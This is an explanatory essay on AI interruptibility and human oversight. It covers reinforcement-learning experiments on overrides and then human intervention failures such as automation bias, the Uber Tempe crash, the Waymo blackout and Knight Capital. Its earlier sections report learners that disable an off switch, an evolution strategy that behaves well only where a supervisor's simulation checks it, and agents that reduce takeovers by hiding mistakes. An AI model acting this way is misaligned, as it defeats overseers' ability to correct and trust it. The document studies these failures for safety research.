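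If nobody changes the system's actions, all four objectives lead to an optimal policy for the same task. With overrides, Bellman optimality and virtual policy value still lead to the policy that would be best if every chosen action took effect. Empirical policy value accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action, because it compares actions as though the system will carry out whichever it picks now. A robot that learns this way may disable an off switch in advance, but it won't disguise its present choice. Reward maximisation also accounts for an override of the current action. An evolution strategy tries many slightly different policies and keeps those that earn more reward, so it can keep policies that reduce overrides that would lower the reward, including policies that only look acceptable to a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment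 in which a system learned to defeat a trained filter on its actions.

Empirical policy value can also fail to produce a stable policy. In one counterexample, a supervisor overrides an action only if the policy always chooses it. The action then looks worse than an alternative, but it looks best if the policy sometimes chooses something else, so no policy satisfies the equations.

### A supervisor who checks a simulation

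Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small world where a supervisor relies on a simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward, which pays 1 point more: 1 instead of 0 in simulation, and 3 instead of 2 in reality. If it enters the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the version of the task it did not choose. Counting these cases, the average rewards are:

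| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm arrived at the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy produced a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks, although nothing in the algorithm represents a supervisor. It needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

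Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable, despite their low scores, because the supervisor keeps catching these agents, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious. This argument is fair if someone reviews the aborted runs and repairs the reward. Indifference to overrides keeps a learner from working around its supervisor, but it does not teach the learner what the supervisor wants. None of the four algorithms learned the honest policy of choosing reality and completing the task both times, which would have earned 1.8 on average.

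### The cost of ignoring overrides

A learner that ignores overrides may also keep driving over a ramp that jams its wheel, and another gridworld from 2017 makes this kind of self-damage easy to test. The agent has to fetch gold worth 50 points, and a flask of whisky worth 5 stands on the way. After drinking it, the agent moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Langlois and Everitt ran the four algorithms on slightly simplified versions of this world and the off-switch world:

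| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both worlds. Q-learning treats the random moves after the whisky like a supervisor's overrides, so it values the whisky as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold. The results for virtual Sarsa are a little less certain, because its runs in the off-switch world fluctuated between strategies during training, probably due to the learning rate the researchers chose.

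Designers can get both behaviours if the training data records human overrides and damage differently. When a human overrides the system, the log should contain the action carried out. When damage changes the action, the log should contain the action the policy chose, so that the failure appears as a property of the world. For the jammed wheel, the record should be "drove straight and ended up against the wall". The algorithm can then learn to avoid the ramp while staying indifferent to the dispatcher. This works only where the change depends on the policy's choice in the present situation, not where a supervisor inspects the policy as a whole. In a real machine, somebody also has to determine whether a person or a fault caused each deviation.

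### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" do not explain the difference

Researchers at first explained these results by the standard distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning algorithms. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn the best policy from data that a different policy produced. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following. Since overrides make a system follow a different policy, researchers expected off-policy algorithms to ignore them and on-policy algorithms to adapt to them. Leike and colleagues explained both the off-switch and the whisky results this way.

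Langlois and Everitt reject the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms as an explanation of how they respond to intervention, because it leads to wrong predictions. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it values the next situation by an action drawn from its current policy, yet in the limit it behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but only the evolution strategy learned to deceive the supervisor's simulation. They argue that an algorithm's response depends on the objective it satisfies once it has finished learning.

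Their account is incomplete for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly and include A2C. In a further test, the system could choose among rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but a perverse override made it less likely to take whichever action its policy favoured. The evolution strategy exploited the override and averaged 0.55. The two Sarsa variants and Q-learning ignored it and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, neither exploited nor ignored it and scored worst, at −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise description of its behaviour to later work. Orseau and Armstrong had also been unsure whether policy gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

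### When one learner's interruptions teach another

An algorithm that is safe for one robot may fail when several robots learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car gets a small penalty for following too closely but gains more from driving fast, so it learns to tailgate. When snow falls and Adam really needs to brake, he no longer dares to, even though his brake pedal still works and his own car has learned nothing wrong.

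El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with one they call dynamic safe interruptibility, because learners that keep adapting to each other may never reach an optimal policy to compare with. The new definition requires that the system keep trying every combination of situation and actions, and that the way it updates an estimate after a given situation and action not depend on how often people interrupt.

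Q-learning can meet both requirements if the learners observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own. Suppose two robots of the second kind earn 1 point whenever they choose the same lane, and robot B prefers lane 1 but picks lane 0 in 5 percent of cases while exploring. Robot A then earns a point in 5 percent of its attempts at lane 0. If a person sends B to lane 1 in 80 percent of all steps, that figure falls to 1 percent. A cannot detect the cause, so its estimate for lane 0 now reflects the human interventions on B.

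The remedy is to signal every robot when somebody has interrupted any of them, so that the algorithm can discard those steps. But discarding data is risky in general. Suppose a robot slides on a ramp in one crossing out of five, and an operator stops it whenever it starts to slide. If the engineers delete all interrupted crossings, the ramp will look perfectly safe in the remaining data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deletion is harmless in their model, where the decision to interrupt depends on the situation before the action and not on its outcome. Human operators, however, often intervene because of how an action is turning out.

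### From lookup tables to larger learners

The proofs concern algorithms that store a separate number for each action in each situation, but most current systems use neural networks, which generalise from one situation to others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may fit too closely to the situations that interruptions push the robot into, and suggest training it more often on data collected long after the last interruption. They also think that θ can rise faster in practice than in the proofs, which allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step.

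Small settings can also matter. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow without its usual multi-step updates, which estimate value from several consecutive steps at a time. With three steps instead of one, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because rewards that followed its random moves now entered the estimate directly. This helps the agent avoid damage, but a learner that takes account of random moves in this way may also take account of human overrides. An engineer who turned multi-step updates back on to speed up training could unintentionally change how the system responds to intervention.

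*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) deals with drones whose policies have a memory, carrying information from one moment to the next. It names research on modified actions as the closest formal model of the interruptions it considers. The older theory does not account for the effect of interruptions on memory. After a pilot has flown a drone around a crane for half a minute, the policy's memory contains a stretch of flight that the policy did not choose and may never have encountered in training. The policy could therefore act badly when it regains control, even if it has learned nothing from the override.

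*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) focuses more on architecture than on the learning algorithm. It calls for AI agents to have shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. With such a mechanism, A2C could not solve the off-switch world as it did, because there would be no button to press. But the mechanism would not help the owner of the robot that stays indoors, because that robot never had control of its shutdown button. A system that learns during operation may therefore need both a tamper-proof switch and an indifferent learning algorithm.

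### Learning from a teacher's preferences

Another way to keep a learner from avoiding interruptions is to train it on human judgements instead of a reward. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, propose a method loosely modelled on how people raise children. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses and asks its "parent" which of two actions to take. At other times it records short clips of its behaviour, and the parent later says which of two clips is better. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose what the parent preferred. If the policy gives the detour a probability of 0.6 and the corridor 0.2, and the parent prefers the corridor, the training error is

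−log( 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) ) ≈ 1.39

and it shrinks as the corridor becomes more likely relative to the detour. Being stopped in the corridor costs the agent nothing, since there is no reward for it to miss.

Frye and Feige tested this in the off-switch gridworld. After the parent had answered 50 questions, they checked whether the policy's preferred route led over the button, and in 100 repetitions it never did. A hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. A larger limitation is that the parent was a computer program that gave perfect answers and always disapproved of avoiding interruption. The experiment therefore shows that the method passes on a teacher's judgement, but not that human teachers would judge correctly. A person watching short clips might well mistake the detour over the button for a harmless change of route.

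The questions also made learning safer. In a world where the agent can fall into water, ordinary reinforcement learning led to about 2,300 falls before it found the best policy. Training on preferences alone reduced this to 47. When the agent also asked for guidance and did so very cautiously, it fell 0.6 times on average and asked about 49 questions. The parent didn't have to be an expert. In a plant-watering task, a parent whose own strategy watered about two plants per episode trained an agent to a nearly optimal level by judging progressively longer clips.

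### Takeovers as training data

Engineers in robotics and autonomous driving often want a system to learn from interventions. When a safety driver takes the wheel, she shows where the policy went wrong and what it should have done. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* notes that some reinforcement learning methods use human overrides as demonstrations or feedback.

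Takeovers are especially useful for policies that imitate people. A robot trained only on good driving has data only from the middle of the aisle. Once a small error carries it towards the shelves, its data no longer cover the situation, so it makes larger errors and drifts further. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by letting the robot's policy drive while an expert labels each situation with the action she would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. Labelling is tiring and unnatural for someone who isn't in control, so a later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert take over whenever she thinks it necessary and trains the policy on the commands she gives while driving.

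Pure imitation seldom makes a robot better than its teacher, so HIL-SERL, a 2024 method for robot arms, combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. A person corrects the arm while it practises on real objects. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, so it learns from the person's commands as well as the arm's own attempts. Its developers reported that arms learned precise assembly tasks within a few hours. Another method, RLIF, uses the takeover itself as the training signal, so the robot learns to act in ways that make the expert step in less often.

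*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) cites RLIF and HG-DAgger, and its title could describe either a success or a failure. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 5 whenever someone takes over. In an aisle the dispatcher can see, it clips a corner in one delivery out of ten and she takes over each time, so it averages 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points per delivery. It would average 1 if it learned to turn properly, but also if it kept clipping corners in an aisle she can't see, and switching aisles may be much easier to learn. Bob's car likewise reduced takeovers by making Adam afraid to brake. Fewer takeovers are therefore weak evidence that a system has improved, unless collisions and near misses also fall in places that people check independently.

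Methods that only copy the expert's commands avoid this problem, because a takeover doesn't lower any score. But what the system learns still depends on why the person took over. When the owner carries the outdoor robot in from the rain, she isn't correcting its choice of work. If she steered it inside by remote control and the engineers trained on her commands, a robot with a rain sensor could learn to come in when it rains, which is what she wants. A robot without one couldn't connect her commands to the rain, and might start going in on dry days. Engineers can reduce this confusion by recording the reason for each takeover, then training on the corrections and keeping interruptions unrelated to the system's mistakes from affecting what it learns. This works only if the person who stepped in has time to give a reason and gives the right one.

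## Whether people can intervene in time and for the better

Engineers who train a robot on human takeovers assume that people step in at the right moments and act better than the robot would have. Stop buttons and human checks on automated decisions rest on the same assumption. A system can accept every intervention and still go uncorrected because the person in charge looked away, misread the screen or made matters worse.

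To intervene usefully, a person needs:

- notice that something is going wrong or soon will
- enough understanding of the situation to choose an intervention that helps
- authority to intervene, without fear of punishment for using it
- time to act before the harm happens
- a better alternative to what the system is doing, which for a stop means a safe state

A system's designers only partly control whether people can intervene in time and for the better. A clerk who has to justify every rejected recommendation to a supervisor, but never an accepted one, has formal authority to reject recommendations but a good reason not to use it. Perez looked for missing authority and missing technical means in some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but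 absent, people mostly lacked the technical capacity in cases of physical harm, and the legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm. Incident collections contain few cases in which somebody stopped a system before it did harm, so the 80 percent figure probably makes successful intervention look rarer than it is.

### A button that nobody pressed

People may fail to use a stop button even when using it seems easy. In February 2026, the shirt of Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, caught in the steps of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, near Boston, and tightened around his throat. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which summarises American press reports on the surveillance video, more than a dozen people passed him before a transit employee stopped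 the escalator. Two tried briefly to help. None of the passers-by pressed the stop button. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the MBTA, the Boston area's transit authority, told the public that anyone can press it in an emergency.

The two people who tried to help may not have thought of the button, or may not have realised that the moving steps were strangling him. The video can't show what the others understood. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, which weakens indifference as an explanation.

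On July 31 a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator, and this time another rider pressed the stop button, as Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports. She escaped with a hand injury. The rider was just ahead of her, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the first accident had been in the news for months, so either closeness or publicity could explain the difference. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) sensibly advises riders to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator, since someone who already knows where the button is won't have to find it in an emergency.

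### Trusting a machine too much or too little

People who supervise AI usually know how to intervene, but they also have to judge whether the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, can distort that judgment. Some people follow a wrong recommendation even when other information contradicts it, and some overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

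Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how wrong AI suggestions affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists assessed breast X-rays on a standard scale after seeing a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of the images with a correct suggestion and 20 percent of those with a wrong one. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Part of each gap arose because correct suggestions helped, and a system that errs in 12 of 40 cases would be unlikely to reach a clinic. Still, both groups misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions, even though they could see the X-rays and had the authority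 to disagree.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether to earn money from a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

Herrmann uses the more general terms over-trust and under-trust, which he takes from Okamura and Yamada, for trust that is higher or lower than a system's reliability warrants. Over-trust endangers equipment and lives, while under-trust wastes effort on needless checks and can make people and machine perform worse together. Trust calibration is the process of bringing trust into line with reliability. Maintenance software can disrupt this process because it often raises false alarms when a plant first introduces it, and operators may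 still ignore its warnings after it has improved.

A reviewer needs more than calibrated trust. Someone who knows that a system is right 98 percent of the time has calibrated trust in it, but still needs a way to tell which 2 percent of its outputs are wrong.

### Practice for the hardest moments

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the plant's operator. The operator then spends most of her time watching, and her skill fades from disuse. When the automation fails, often because conditions are unusual, she has to work out what state the plant is in and control it by hand, with less practice than operators had before automation. Bainbridge also pointed to vigilance research, which suggests that even a motivated person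 can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its supervisor gets at intervening. If a machine needs help once every 10 hours, its supervisor gets some practice on most working days. If it needs help once every 10,000 hours, a supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year waits five years on average for the first case. The second machine is far safer, but its supervisor is much less likely to be ready to intervene. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

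NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car hit a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, after a serious lapse in its operator's attention. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator behind the wheel, when the woman began to push a bicycle across the road ahead. The driving software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system was designed to handle. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking to the operator at that point, and had also deactivated Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

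The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car, travelling at 39 miles per hour, hit and killed the pedestrian.

At the car's earlier speed of 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

20 × 1.5 + 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 59 metres

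to stop. The car was roughly 110 metres away when the software first detected the pedestrian, but only about 20 metres away when the operator looked up. An alert driver might not have seen the woman as early as the sensors did, since it was dark. The NTSB nevertheless found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It ruled out fatigue, impairment and unfamiliarity with the system as factors. But it also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. These findings are in tension. If people typically become inattentive when they watch a machine that nearly always works, a design that relies on them to intervene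 at the last second will eventually fail, whoever the operator is.

### How long a takeover takes

Drivers need several seconds to take over an automated car, even when it prompts them to. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a motorway simulator at about 70 miles per hour. The car occasionally prompted them to resume control, with no hazard ahead and no deadline. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when reading a magazine. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. A real car at that speed would have travelled about 800 metres in that time.

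Drivers take over from an automated car faster when the situation is urgent. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, many of them with a hazard in the road, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, so a designer can't safely plan around a single figure. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle decided more quickly than those given 7 seconds, but generally made worse decisions.

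Drivers may have both hands on the wheel before they are fully in control. In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. Because nobody gets hurt in a simulator, drivers may perform better or more carelessly than they would on the road. A larger limitation is that the car alerts the driver to take over in these experiments. If a car misreads the road without detecting its mistake, the driver gets no alert and has to notice the problem first, which takes time that these experiments don't measure.

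### When review adds errors

Slower decisions allow a reviewer more time, but a check can still do more harm than good. Suppose software decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who looks at all of them corrects 60 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct decisions. The number of errors afterwards is

20 − 0.6 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 20 − 12 + 49 = 57

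Of the insurer's 1,000 decisions, 20 are wrong before the reviewer sees them. She corrects most of those, but she also changes one in twenty of the 980 correct decisions to a wrong one. That adds 49 errors, so the insurer ends up with nearly three times as many as it had before her review.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and f the share of correct outputs that she spoils. With these figures, she would have to spoil fewer than about 1.2 percent of the correct decisions. Alternatively, the same reviewer would be useful for a worse system, one with an error rate above about 7.7 percent. An insurer that improves its software and keeps the same review can therefore turn a helpful check into a harmful one.

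Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the software's 20 errors each deprive a family of its income, and the reviewer's 49 each cost the insurer a small payment, the review may be well worth having. In this example, the review prevents as much harm as it causes when one of the software's errors is about four times as harmful as one of the reviewer's.

Real decision-makers differ a great deal in whether their overrides help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. The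 study had to estimate how released and detained defendants compare, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

Overrides seem to have helped in a child welfare office in Pennsylvania. Its software scored the risk to a child after each call to a hotline, but a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff could compare the score with what callers had told them and with other records.

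Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to bring gains where the people alone were better than the AI, and losses where the AI alone was better. This matches the insurance claims example, although the experiments covered many ways of working with AI besides review.

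### Green's criticism of human oversight

If many reviewers can't reliably find a system's errors, a rule that requires review may make a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

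Green first objects that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to perform these functions well, so the policies offer less protection than they seem to. He also objects that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. A council that hesitates to buy unreliable fraud-detection software may agree once the vendor points out that a clerk will check every result. When the software later flags an innocent family, the vendor and the council can blame the clerk.

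Another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) makes this worry more plausible. People were much more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. The chance to intervene can apparently raise people's trust more than it improves the result.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the justification and evidence. Green's argument is strongest for clerks who see only a score and have a minute for each case. It is weaker for staff who have independent information, like those at the child welfare office, but an agency with such staff should be able to produce the evidence he asks for.

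### Better interfaces

One reply to Green is that poor tools explain much of the poor supervision. Herrmann accepts that people won't have the time or capacity to monitor every automated process around them, and wants interfaces that make occasional intervention easy by suggesting possible interventions and letting people revise them quickly. He also wants these interfaces to encourage experiments. For example, the plant operator who leaves a suspect pump running learns how far she can trust the warnings.

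An interface can also counter automation bias by making people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), some participants had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's recommendation or request it. These participants followed wrong recommendations less often than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a firm that chooses software by user satisfaction might well reject them. Better interfaces also do little to help a person who has only a second to intervene.

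### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Another approach is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose the insurance software can identify the 100 claims it is least certain about, and these include 15 of its 20 errors. The same reviewer, checking only these claims, corrects 9 errors and wrongly changes about 4 of the 85 correct decisions. The total falls from 20 errors to about 15, with a tenth of the work.

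The other 5 errors now get no review. The software was confident about them, and they may include its strangest mistakes. Anyone who uses selective review should therefore also check a random sample of the remaining claims to estimate how many errors the selection misses. Seeing harder cases may also change how the reviewer works. She gets more practice with difficult claims, which Bainbridge would welcome, but she may come to expect an error in every file and wrongly change more than 5 percent of the correct decisions.

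Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not consistently improve radiologists' diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and did not account for the overlap between the predictions and what they had already seen. They concluded that it would be better to assign most cases to either the radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

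### Stopping first and then calling a person

For fast machines, the most convincing answer is to have the machine reach a safe state by itself and then call a person, so that nobody has to intervene within a second. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping works partly this way. A car that asks its driver to take over normally gives her at least ten seconds, and stops if she doesn't respond. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman says that autonomous vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when they are uncertain how to proceed.

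Answers from remote workers can come late when hundreds of cars request help at about the same time, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire darkened roughly a third of the city, including its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo says the outage caused a spike in these requests, and that the resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the failed traffic lights, an explanation that suits the company, but it acknowledged the backlog against its own interest.

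Press reports and a public hearing in March 2026 provided the numbers that Waymo left out. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and that there were 1,593 stoppages there. The city transportation authority's figure of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis therefore seems to count stoppages as cars. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and had received no requests from other cities, each would have had more than eleven of these cars to look after.

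A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose 20 assistants each answer one request per minute. If 15 requests arrive per minute, few cars wait long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by 5 cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will stand still for 15 minutes. A company can plan its staffing by assuming that cars run into difficulties independently, but a blackout gives them all the same difficulty at once.

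The stationary cars were often in the way. According to SFCTA, the transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. People outside the company had trouble intervening as well. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

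Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars contact remote staff less often. It can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as one of its directors says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes a human check in the unusual conditions for which Waymo introduced it. That may be reasonable if the check seldom changed what a car did, but Waymo's account doesn't include how often the assistants told a car to wait. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

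Extra staff would shorten the queue, but where a car waits matters at least as much. Staff need to respond within seconds if a car stops in the middle of a junction, whereas a car at the kerb can wait an hour without holding up an ambulance.

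## What the ability to intervene contributes to safety

The ability to intervene could make an AI system safer in four ways. It can reduce how long a fault causes harm, let engineers repair the fault, allow people to use a system before anyone has foreseen every situation it might face, and keep somebody answerable for what the system does. An intervention doesn't always bring all of these benefits. For example, a stop button on a warehouse robot cuts the harm short without repairing the fault, and a software update may repair a fault long after the damage has occurred.

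### Detecting, deciding and halting

If a fault does harm at a steady rate until somebody stops the system, then

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a robot with a loose gripper damages goods worth $50 a minute. Staff take 10 minutes to notice, 4 minutes to decide to stop it and 1 minute to reach the stop button, so the damage comes to $750. Extra buttons along the aisle could save at most the last minute, or $50. An alarm that went off after 1 minute would save $450.

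The formula doesn't fit every kind of harm. When a car hits a pedestrian, most of the injury happens on impact, so stopping the car helps mainly if it happens before then. Some harm also continues after the system is stopped, as it does for families whose benefit payments a faulty classifier has already cut off.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software error. The system at fault, SMARS, was conventional automation with the narrow task of splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to stock exchanges. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

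A technician copying new code to the system's eight servers had missed one. On that server, incoming orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change to the code had disconnected the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. SMARS made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The SEC did not divide the 45 minutes into stages, but most of the delay seems to have come from deciding what to do. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because several systems used that account. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked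 for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and raised the rate of harm.

An effective stop would therefore mainly have reduced the time to decide, by letting staff disconnect the system first and look for the cause afterwards. An automatic limit could have removed that time altogether. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These positions together grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a limit of, say, $100 million, connected to the order system, would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds. If the loss had been proportional to the positions, the error would have cost about $7 million.

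Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. The account in question had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when positions exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Earlier detection could have prevented the loss. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

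### Repairing the fault

Operators can limit the harm from a failure by stopping the system, and can sometimes prevent the next failure by repairing it. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons for changing an AI agent's goal after its developers have set it, all of which also apply to narrow systems. First, the developers may have specified the wrong goal. For example, warehouse robots rewarded for speed may break goods. Second, the system may have learned the right goal badly, or may apply it wrongly in unfamiliar conditions. Third, the owner's wishes may change.

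Stopping a system gives engineers time to repair it, and the best-developed procedures allow a restart only after the repair. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries. Airlines could fly the aircraft again only after modifying the battery system by an approved method. Perez points out that this order, like the later grounding of the 737 MAX, set no date for the aircraft's return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. The aircraft returned to service on evidence that the operators had removed the risk. He argues that AI law has no equivalent sequence of halt, repair, validation and conditional return.

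An owner who can repair a system may still repair too little of it. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. The firm changed that system's controls and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

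### Use before every case is known

If people can stop and repair a system, its owner can begin using it while some faults are still unknown. Hudson describes this approach for large language models, whose developers usually correct major problems before release and patch rarer ones afterwards. He considers it largely successful so far, but notes that it relies on models either accepting changes or being unable to resist them. Most narrow systems are unable to resist changes.

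Whether early use is acceptable depends on how bad an unknown fault could be. Suppose a firm tests its robots for 1,000 hours without a fault. By a common statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 faults per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet that works 1,600 hours a day might have about 5 faults a day. If each fault costs $20 a minute and staff end it within 5 minutes, the firm loses at most about $480 a day. It also learns about faults that its tests missed. If a single fault could kill someone before staff could intervene, the same test would be far too short.

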